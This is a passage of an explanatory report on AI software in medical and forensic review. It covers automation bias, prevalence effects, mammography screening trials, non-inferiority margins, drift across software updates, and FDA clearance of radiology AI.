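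Doctors' impressions are a poor substitute for such experiments. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of doctors who used AI drafts of discharge summaries thought they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated savings of more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. A trial described in UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* randomly assigned 284 outpatient physicians to Epic's summaries or usual care. Its stated goal is to reduce mental workload, so it may provide little evidence about whether the physicians' decisions were right.

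### Links to the source

The usual remedy for errors is to link each statement in a summary to the note it came from. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a New York hospital that did this after senior physicians found more inaccuracies in notes that began as AI drafts. (Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output when other evidence should overrule it.)

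Links to the source record make false statements in a summary easier to check, and readers need the help. Cancer specialists found on average only 47.8% of the errors that researchers had planted in complex discharge summaries (Targeted Oncology, 2026). Links don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link from. A doctor could check every sentence against the record this way and still not learn about a penicillin allergy that the summary left out.

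A claim in a summary can be false even when its link leads to a note that supports it. Gao and colleagues checked 187 claims from Scout by hand and found six that the cited material did not properly support. Two of the six were true but lacked the right citation. Some of the other four came from old notes that newer ones contradicted. A doctor who followed the link for one of these would find a real note that matched the claim, and might not look for a later one.

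To reveal omissions, software has to mark passages in the record that the summary does not cover. Bedi and colleagues tested this with three clinicians, who completed 75 reviews. The clinicians had both the source and the summary and knew to look for missing content, but without help they found only 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. They may have considered some of the rest unimportant. When software flagged likely omissions, the clinicians found 60.3% themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. Including omissions that only the software flagged, the total was 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

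It is unclear whether the flags improved the summaries. Clinicians' edits removed a similar share of omissions with and without them, according to an automated check. Flagging can also defeat the purpose of a summary, because a doctor who reads every flagged sentence may end up reading most of the record. To keep the average share of unflagged omissions below 15%, the software had to flag 62% of the sentences in one set of hospital records and 66% in another.

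Lin and colleagues' program ranks the missing sentences by importance, so it can show a much shorter list. At least one clinician agreed with more than half of its top ten, and checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. But the program learned to rank importance from summaries that doctors had written. If those doctors habitually left out a certain kind of fact, the program will probably rank it low.

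## How experts read differently after a machine

A radiologist who catches 90% of cancers in an ordinary queue may catch more or fewer once software has labelled the exams or removed most of the normal ones. The 90% figure holds only for the conditions in which researchers measured it, and the software changes those conditions. Replay studies have to assume that radiologists read the same way with the software as without it, and so does anyone who multiplies a machine's sensitivity by an expert's.

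Readers may show automation bias, following the machine's output too readily. They may respond to prevalence, the share of cases they review that have a finding, because people who see findings frequently tend to report more of them, both real and false. They may also change their threshold for calling a case positive. The table shows how each change usually affects the reader's errors.

| Change | Misses | False alarms |
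|---|---|---|
| Reader follows a wrong negative label | More | Same |
| Reader follows a wrong positive label | Same | More |
| Findings become more common in the pile | Fewer | More |
| Findings become rarer in the pile | More | Fewer |
| Reader accepts weaker evidence | Fewer | More |
| Reader demands stronger evidence | More | Fewer |

Prevalence acts largely by shifting the reader's decision threshold, so changes in prevalence and changes in threshold have similar effects. But the threshold can also shift while the mix of cases stays the same, for example when a reader sees how rarely the software flags anything. A change in the mix may also affect how long readers search, as well as how they decide.

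### Following a wrong label

Researchers measure automation bias by showing readers incorrect labels and comparing their answers with unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how false marks on scans of the brain's arteries affected readers. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without the software. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had so few readers that individual differences could explain part of this pattern.

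Experience gave only partial protection in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct grades fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

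*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) measured missed cancers directly. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In three sessions they also saw invented AI results, 12 of them wrong. For the four cancers that the invented results called normal, the miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI results to between 20.7% and 33.0% with them. For the eight healthy patients called abnormal, the false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The size of the increase in missed cancers is very uncertain, because five radiologists reading four cancers produce only 20 readings per session.

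In the British mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers who could not see the program's marks caught the nine unmarked cancers 46% of the time. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a separate group who could see the marks caught them only 21% of the time. Detection was less than half as high with the marks visible, even though the exams stayed in the pile. With rule-out, readers would not have seen these exams and would have caught none of the nine cancers.

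These experiments probably exaggerate how often labels mislead readers in practice, because their labels were wrong much more often than those of good screening software. But readers may follow software more readily if it is nearly always right. Other readers tend to reject what the software tells them, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. A reader who rejects correct warnings will still miss cancers that the software has found.

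Nobody reads the exams that the software rules out, so automation bias can affect only the reading of the rest. A radiologist who knows that the software did not clear an exam has some reason to be suspicious of it, which favours false alarms over misses. But if the software also marks suspicious areas, a cancer outside them may get less attention.

### A pile with more cancers

Rule-out also makes findings more common among the remaining exams. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested an extreme case with 758 mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion, shared the double reading and consensus. Together they read every exam without AI, and again with it at least six weeks later. The table compares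 their decisions with those of the original screening programme and with the software's own results.

| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive among 379 women with cancer | 232 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Positive among 379 healthy women | 6 | 124 | 53 | 15 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original radiologists and raised 118 more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was among the cases and subconsciously lowered their threshold for flagging one.

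A lower threshold probably explains only part of the change. Under a simple model that assumes suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the original radiologists could have caught 307 cancers with about 23 false alarms instead of 124. The study radiologists were different people. They also had no earlier images or medical history for comparison, which would have made healthy women harder to recognise.

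Lowering the threshold can be the right response when software has already filtered the exams. In this experiment, each extra detection came with fewer than two false alarms. If radiologists changed their decisions to the same extent in ordinary screening, where 0.7% of women have cancer, there would be about 220 false alarms for each extra cancer detected, more than the 162 that Fan and colleagues considered worthwhile. Among the Norwegian exams that remained after software excluded 90%, about one in 19 had a detectable cancer, so there would be about 28 false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

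Real rule-out piles are much less enriched than the Stockholm set, so the effect should be smaller. Recall rates rose in the Spanish AITIC trial, which is consistent with this effect, but the radiologists also had the program's marks, so the trial cannot separate the influence of the marks from that of the enriched pile.

Prevalence has the opposite effect in the low-risk group, where cancer is rarer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to become less sensitive when reading these exams. That could lead to more missed cancers under MASAI's protocol, in which only one radiologist read each low-risk exam.

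### Moving towards the software's threshold

In the Stockholm study's second session, the radiologists saw the software's scores and marks. The researchers had set the software's cut-off to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, which was far stricter than the threshold the study radiologists were using. With the software, the radiologists raised 71 fewer false alarms and found 23 fewer cancers than in the first session. They missed 39 cancers they had found earlier and found 16 they had missed.

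Before consensus, individual radiologists switched their readings from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. Fifty-seven of the exams switched to negative were from women with cancer. Most of the switches involved faint suspicions, and the radiologists rarely gave up a strong one.

Under the same bell-curve model, a stricter threshold alone would have reduced the false alarms from 124 to about 97. They actually fell to 53, so the radiologists also got better at telling the two groups apart. The software probably helped, although the radiologists had also seen the images before.

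Among the exams the filter passed, the radiologists avoided only about three false alarms for each additional cancer they missed, too few to justify the missed cancers. In ordinary screening, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would avoid about 440 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. A program's cut-off may therefore suit the whole population but be too strict for radiologists who read only the exams a filter has passed.

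### Tags and warnings in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of routine screening with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed a warning only if a radiologist had read the exam and called it normal. The warning marked the suspicious area and included a prompt to reconsider.

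At least one of the two readers used the AI software for 260,739 women, who made up the AI group. Radiologists saw warnings on 2,233 of these exams and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false alarms per cancer. The researchers state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

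Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal. If nobody had read those exams, 1.2% of the group's 1,679 detected cancers would have been missed. That may understate the loss, because the tag could have made the radiologists less alert. In the control group, where neither reader submitted a report through the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the software also classified as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

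Chance could explain much of the gap. The groups are also not strictly comparable, because radiologists chose which exams to read with the software. Radiologists sent tagged exams to a consensus conference about equally often in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which is evidence against careless reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, but exams without suspicious features are quicker to read anyway. PRAIM therefore leaves the effect of the tag uncertain. But the comparison shows that a count of cancers lost to rule-out can be too low if the baseline comes from radiologists who have seen the software's classification.

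The choice of software also complicates PRAIM's main comparison. Some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI viewer, then read the rest in their usual program, which had better zoom tools and made it easier to share annotations at consensus conferences. The researchers call this reading-behaviour bias. It left the control group with more of the suspicious exams, and so more cancers to find, which would make the AI look less effective than it was.

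The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave more weight to exams that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given the radiologists and the software's result. The correction matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Called back, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
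| Called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A placebo test, in which the method should have found no effect, gave a difference of only 0.8%, which supports the adjustment. But the result for call-backs changes direction with the adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if nobody read the tagged exams. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and call-backs would fall by 15.0%. Like a replay, this estimate assumes that readers would read the remaining exams the same way as before. About one exam in 160 had a detected cancer across the whole study, compared with one in 70 among the untagged exams.

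### Ranked lists of fingerprints

A fingerprint search system can search millions of stored prints, and it ranks the candidates it gives the examiner by their similarity to the print from the crime scene. Real matches are usually at the top, so they are fairly common there and rare further down the list.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order in which the system ranks candidates affects examiners' judgments. They gave 23 examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 crime-scene prints, a total of 55,200 comparisons. The examiners thought this was ordinary casework. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom.

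In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) concluded that the true match's position in a candidate list affected how often examiners missed it, but this holds only with allowance for how fast they worked. Examiners missed the match in 26.2% of cases when it was at the top, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% low down and 26.3% at the bottom, and these differences could be due to chance. But they spent longer on the top candidate, and position mattered more when they worked fast, with a quick comparison more likely to end in a miss if the match was lower on the list.

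The evidence on false identifications is clearer, although examiners made only 49, of which 37 were probably wrong clicks. With or without those 37, the false identifications were concentrated near the top of the lists. Some occurred even though the true match was further down the list, so a lack of better candidates cannot fully explain them.

Two other experiments in the 2011 report gave mixed results. In one, shuffling the candidates raised the odds of a miss by nearly half, but it also changed the similarity scores examiners saw beside the prints. The other again varied the position of the match and found no overall effect on misses.

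A larger database also calls for a different threshold. The more prints a system searches, the more likely it is to find a very similar one from the wrong person, so the same degree of similarity is weaker evidence of a match. Dror and Wertheim connect this problem with a wrong identification in the Madrid bombing case. They found no guidelines that told examiners how to adjust. Their database held prints from only about 3,000 people, so the experiment may understate the risk of false identifications. In its review of fingerprint evidence, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) asks whether there is an adequate scientific basis for understanding the accuracy of search systems and the potential for contextual bias.

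### Reading first, hiding labels and planting tests

Having experts record their own judgement before they see the machine's can limit automation bias, but they can still abandon a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students.

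PRAIM's warning system avoids this problem by appearing only after a negative reading. The warning can lead a radiologist to call a woman back but not to dismiss a suspicion, so the warning itself can add false alarms but not misses. The normal tags lack this safeguard because radiologists see them before reading the images. However, an unaided first reading saves no reading time, and it does not remove the prevalence effect if a filter has already removed cases.

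The order of reading may also affect legal blame. In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. This gives radiologists a legal reason to read scans before seeing the AI's result, but it is not evidence that doing so reduces mistakes.

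Hiding the label removes its direct influence, but the reader also loses any benefit from correct labels. Dror and Wertheim say search systems could easily present candidates in random order, but they want evidence on whether ranking helps examiners before they recommend random order. Changing how a label is presented has mixed effects. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment with 220 physicians. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% if the AI highlighted an area of the X-ray and 85.3% if it showed similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

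A hospital can't easily hide the composition of a filtered pile, since the Stockholm radiologists seem to have worked it out. It could mix excluded exams back in, but this uses up time the filter saved. With PRAIM's figures, diluting the pile from one cancer in 70 exams to one in 100 would mean returning about a third of the excluded exams.

Planted test cases show how well experts read in normal working conditions. Dror and Wertheim's experiment shows that planting them is feasible, at least for fingerprints. In screening, however, a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year might see 70 cancers. Planting 100 more to measure sensitivity to within about six percentage points would more than double the prevalence, which might make radiologists more alert than usual. Planting fewer each year would disturb the work less, but the results would take several years. To detect automation bias, the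 clinic would also have to include cancers that the software wrongly labels as normal.

### Checking after the report

Software can also check an expert's work after the report is finished, when it can no longer influence the first reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities in the images, another extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports, and the system flagged any disagreement between the two.

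The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1% of those in the study. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed these and passed 47 to the hospitals, whose own radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant missed findings: 25 lung nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of dense lung tissue. This was about one finding for every 720 X-rays in the study and one for every 150 flags. The company's radiologist spent about three seconds on each flagged X-ray and less than five hours overall, or roughly eight minutes per confirmed finding.

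The 35 missed findings are a minimum, because nobody checked the 5,242 X-rays that the company's radiologist dismissed, and the system could not flag findings that the software also missed. In the Danish chest X-ray study, hospital reports missed critical findings on about 7 X-rays per 1,000, compared with 1.4 relevant missed findings per 1,000 in this study. The patients and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that the check may have caught only some of the misses.

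A check run after the report is written cannot hide anything from the first reader, though it could make radiologists less careful if they come to rely on it. It also creates another set of X-rays to review. More than 99% of the flags were false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may start to dismiss real findings. A hospital could test for this by placing known misses among the flagged X-rays and counting how many the reviewer catches.

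## What "no worse than the status quo" means and how it is tested

Hospitals and software makers often defend using AI triage or compression before expert review by claiming that it is no worse than the status quo. Testing this claim requires deciding what to compare the new process with, which outcome to count, how much worsening to tolerate and which patients the claim covers. Changing any of these choices can reverse the result.

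A single radiologist with software might do worse than two radiologists, the standard in Germany, but better than one, the standard in the United States, so the same arrangement could fail the test in Germany and pass it in the United States. The result also depends on which outcome is tested. In the Spanish AITIC trial, the AI strategy passed on cancer detection but failed on call-backs, with a 5% limit for both. Most of the cancers that the program removed from radiologists' review in that trial were in tomosynthesis exams, so a result from ordinary mammograms might not apply to tomosynthesis.

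The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that researchers agree in advance to count as "no worse". In the Manchester trial of cervical slides, machine-guided reading had 0.92 times the sensitivity of ordinary reading, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.95. Machine-guided reading would have counted as "no worse" with a margin of 15%, even though the loss was almost certainly real, but not with a margin of 5%.

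### Replacing a stage or inserting one

When software replaces the technicians who select excerpts from heart recordings, researchers can give both the same recordings and compare what each leaves out. A filter placed in front of radiologists who used to read every exam doesn't replace an earlier selection step, so the only fair comparison is between the whole diagnostic process with and without the filter.

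Comparing a filter with the expert gives the wrong answer about whether inserting the filter makes detection worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, the machine passed 980 and the expert caught 900, so a side-by-side test would favour the machine, even though placing it before the expert lowers the number caught.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as a replacement for one or both of the two radiologists who read each exam. Ciurescu and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and that AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the study's standard for "no worse". Neither result shows how many cancers the programme would find if the same software removed some exams before either radiologist saw them.

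Even if a new stage has the same sensitivity as the old one, it can add misses by dropping more of the findings that experts would have caught. A comparison of the two stages is therefore safest when it includes how many of those findings each one drops. If the new stage also changes how experts work, for example by sending them more false alarms, researchers need to compare the whole process, from the first stage through expert review.

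### How a non-inferiority test works

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that two paths perform equally well and look for evidence against that. In a non-inferiority trial, they assume instead that the new path is worse by at least the margin. They choose the outcome and the margin before seeing any results, and calculate how many people they need. They then run both paths, estimate the difference or ratio between them, and calculate a confidence interval, usually 95%.

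If the end of the confidence interval least favourable to the new path is within the margin, the new path is non-inferior. If that end lies beyond the margin, the trial has not shown non-inferiority, though the new path may still be just as good as the old one. A path whose true loss exactly equals the margin will pass only about one time in 40.

Finding "no significant difference" is much easier than showing that a new path is no worse. If 18 of 10,000 women on the old path and 25 of 10,000 on the new one developed interval cancers, the difference would not be significant (p-value about 0.3). But the ratio would be 1.39, with a confidence interval from about 0.76 to 2.5, so the new path might more than double the number of interval cancers. A smaller trial would be even less likely to find a significant difference, which is why the Canadian study of thin CT slices could not show that compression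 was safe.

Among the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5, p = 0.052). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the two rates as similar in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Given the interval, the result was good evidence that AI did not reduce detection, but poor evidence that the rates were similar. In the full trial, the ratio was 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51), a significant difference.

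The interim analysis also had a safety limit requiring the AI group's detection rate to be above 3 per 1,000. The AI group could have met this limit while finding 40% fewer cancers than the control group. A limit like this can stop a disastrous trial early, but it is far too loose to show that a new path is no worse.

### MASAI's margin

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its margin allowed at most 20% more of them with AI. Lång and colleagues say they chose this margin by considering interval cancers together with the reading workload, so they were prepared to accept some more interval cancers in return for less reading.

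Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The table converts these ratios into rates, using the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, and into numbers of women. The AI group had 53,043 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | Ratio | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Interval cancers in 53,043 women |
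|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.65 | 1.1 | 61 |
| AI group, as observed | 0.88 | 1.55 | 82 |
| Same rate as control group | 1.00 | 1.76 | 93 |
| Upper limit | 1.18 | 2.1 | 110 |
| Margin | 1.20 | 2.1 | 112 |

The upper limit is just below the margin, so the trial passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The result is compatible with as many as 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under standard reading. In a country that screens a million women, that difference would mean about 320 more interval cancers.

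The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had planned to test this as a secondary hypothesis, but the confidence interval includes 1 and the p-value was 0.41. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI-assisted screening reduced interval cancers by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the same percentage but notes that it was not statistically significant.

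MASAI was also too small. If the two paths were equally good, it had only about a one in five chance of passing, judging by the width of its confidence interval. The researchers had expected at least an 80% chance of success with 100,000 women, so they probably assumed that AI would reduce interval cancers. At the control group's rate of interval cancers, a trial of two equal paths would need roughly 270,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, and nearly a million in each with a 10% margin. Buyse, De Backer and colleagues (2024) object to such demands in cancer treatment, where they believe the cost of non-inferiority trials has held back research into lower doses and shorter courses of drugs.

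Exams that the software could not process got standard reading, but the researchers still counted those women in the AI group. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of adopting the software with standard reading as a fallback, since some exams will always fail to process. But it also makes the two groups more alike, which makes any harm from the software look smaller and a non-inferiority test easier to pass.

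The result applies most directly to programmes like the Swedish one. MASAI used one make of X-ray machine, and radiologists at a single unit read all the exams. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, unlike in Germany. Most women were due for screening again after 18 months or two years. British women wait three years, which leaves more time for a missed cancer to cause symptoms.

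### Drift across replacements

Small losses can add up even if every replacement passes its test. Suppose a path starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each of five replacements loses 2% of the sensitivity that remains. Sensitivity falls to 88.2%, 86.4%, 84.7%, 83.0% and finally about 81%. If the margin is 5% and each trial compares a new version only with the one before it, all five can pass in large enough trials.

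Drug-trial researchers call this drift biocreep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because manufacturers can change software quickly and cheaply. A well-meant change can make software worse, for example if the manufacturer simplifies it to use fewer measurements or repeatedly tunes it to the same training data.

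Five losses in a row are a worst case, since most updates aim to improve the software and some succeed. A fixed comparator prevents the drift. If every new version must be within 5% of the original, the third replacement in the example should fail, because its sensitivity of 84.7% is nearly 6% below the original's 90%.

Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving updates automatically. An update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and could not be more than five percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, they tried to cause drift. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposed updates improved at first, then went through alternating periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

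| Comparator for each update | Gradual decline (original 0.788) | Improvement, then ups and downs (original 0.697) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version with the latest approved one allowed sensitivity to fall by more than seven points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation this allowed later versions to lose gains that earlier ones had made. If the original was poor, software that has improved a lot can get much worse again and still pass. Comparing each new version with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

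This stricter rule can delay good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that kept making large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under the strict rule and 0.771 when updates had to match only the latest version. None of the rules they tested works well if patients or equipment change so much that the ranking of the versions keeps shifting.

Losses can build up in the same way when a hospital adds or changes stages before expert review. It might start compressing its images, add a filter a few years later and then replace the filter. If it compares each change with current practice, the status quo already includes the losses from earlier changes. To measure the total loss, the hospital needs to compare its current process with the one it used before the first change, which is possible only if it has kept some original images and records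 of how experts read them.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

American regulation also relies on comparisons with earlier products. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not make the device less safe or effective. FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

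A device that FDA has cleared can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a chain of comparisons can form. The first device of a new type has no predicate and goes through a separate process called De Novo. For triage software, the first was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. FDA authorised it in February 2018, creating a new category that other manufacturers could then use. That category now includes software for chest X-rays, such as a program that FDA found substantially equivalent in April 2020, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*.

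Triage software in this category must leave every case in the reading queue and must not mark or point to a particular place in the image. Some products do less than the category allows. Lunit's chest X-ray program, for example, only flags images and does not change their order, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics.

Because a radiologist is supposed to read every case anyway, a manufacturer can get a triage program cleared without showing what would happen if nobody read the cases it leaves unflagged. A hospital that used the program to rule out exams would be adding a step that can lose findings, without evidence of how the whole process performs. The manufacturer of a rule-out program probably could not use triage software as its predicate, because the two have different intended uses.

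FDA's category rules partly protect against drift. Manufacturers of triage software must test it on its own and show that it provides effective triage, for example by getting urgent images read sooner. FDA's *Product Classification* describes one group of these programs as having an AUC above 95%. This minimum stays the same however long the chain of predicates becomes, but later products could still only just meet it even if the first was excellent.

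Software that marks suspicious areas must meet a stricter standard: under an order in the Federal Register (2020), its manufacturer must show that it improves readers' performance. The natural comparison is with readers working without the software, a baseline that stays much the same from one product to the next. Under the same order, such software may not replace a radiologist's review or perform triage.

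Critics object that equivalence to an earlier product is little evidence that a device benefits patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed 1,357 AI devices. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The researchers list reliance on predicates as one barrier to better evidence. They also acknowledge that FDA receives information the public cannot see, so a lack of published trials does not prove that the agency has ignored safety.

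### The 2026 refusal

The main defence of the system came in response to a proposal to weaken it. In October 2025, FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the petition would let a manufacturer with one cleared product launch a similar one without FDA review if it monitored the new product after launch. The proposal covered software that triages, detects or diagnoses disease. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would let entirely new products skip review, not just updates to existing ones.

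The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, defended the current process in a letter, arguing that it keeps poor algorithms off the market (quoted in Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

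One reason FDA gave was that finding one device equivalent to its predicate does not show that the manufacturer's methods will suit its next device. This limits how far anyone can rely on a chain of clearances. FDA had looked at every device it cleared under one product code over several years. It had put all of the applications on hold during review, each partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a cleared product. This is good evidence that a previous clearance does not guarantee sound testing, but weaker evidence that review keeps out bad software, because all of these devices were eventually cleared.

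FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a device became less safe or effective. As Carey reports, FDA pointed out that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the software's warning is right. Missed cancers are even harder to notice.

That argument weakens one reason FDA gave in 2020 for not requiring data on how marking software performed after it went on sale. A commenter had asked FDA to require this data when it relaxed the rules for the software. FDA refused, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years. But if users cannot easily recognise the software's errors, a lack of reports is weak evidence that it works well. By 2026, FDA was citing the limits of monitoring after sale as a reason to keep its reviews, according to the Becker's Hospital Review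 article *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

FDA suggested that manufacturers instead use predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance the changes a manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Once FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The choice of comparator is then part of the plan. A plan that tests each update only against the latest version could allow the same drift as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, even if the manufacturer followed it exactly.

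## Whether a component that is no worse should be accepted

A machine stage can pass a non-inferiority trial and still be a poor choice for a particular hospital. The hospital also has to consider whom the remaining errors harm, whether staff would notice a fault, and what the stage offers in return. The usual case for adopting such a component has five premises:

1. Doctors and patients already accept the present way of working, including its errors.
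2. The component makes no more errors than what it replaces.
3. The rest of the path works as well as before.
4. The component's errors are no more serious, and no group of patients suffers more from them.
5. The component brings some other benefit, such as faster results.

If all five are true, a hospital that refuses the component prevents no harm, because its patients suffer at least as many errors without it and also miss the benefit.

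### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a perfect tool can also harm patients. In the study of portable heart recordings, the program missed about 3 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44. If those figures held in ordinary practice, a clinic with 10,000 patients a year that kept using technicians for two years while it waited for a flawless program would miss about 820 more diagnoses than if it had used the existing program.

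The case is also strong where scans wait in a queue. Suppose a hospital takes 110 scans each working day and its radiologists can read 100. After 250 working days, 2,500 scans are waiting, and a new scan waits 25 working days to be read. A program that cleared a fifth of the scans would leave the radiologists 88 a day, so no queue would form. Suppose also that 1% of the year's 27,500 scans show something serious, and that the program clears 2% of those by mistake. Five or six patients would wrongly get a normal result, but about 270 would avoid a delay. If a wrong result and a harmful delay are equally bad, the program does more good than harm as long as the delay would have harmed more than one in 50 patients with serious findings.

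The benefit comes entirely from shortening the queue. In a hospital that reads every scan on the day it arrives, the same program would wrongly clear the same five or six patients without shortening anyone's wait. Even a hospital with a queue may have a safer way to shorten it, such as paying radiologists elsewhere to read the ten extra scans a day.

### What people accept, and why

People may tolerate errors because nobody has counted them or because the hospital lacks money, not because they consider them acceptable. Probably few doctors who received reports on heart recordings knew that technicians were missing a fifth of the critical arrhythmias. If hospitals hold new tools only to current error rates, a failing they ought to fix may become permanent.

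But refusing the component does not fix the existing failing either. A clinic that cannot find a second radiologist will have one reader per mammogram whether or not it buys software. The objection is decisive only if the hospital could realistically do better and the component would make that less likely. For example, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* warns that radiologists may lose their skill at a task they leave to software, which matters if they have to take over when it fails. Similarly, a clinic that has dismissed its technicians cannot quickly go back to using them. The fair comparison is therefore with the best arrangement the hospital could actually run, which may be better than its current one.

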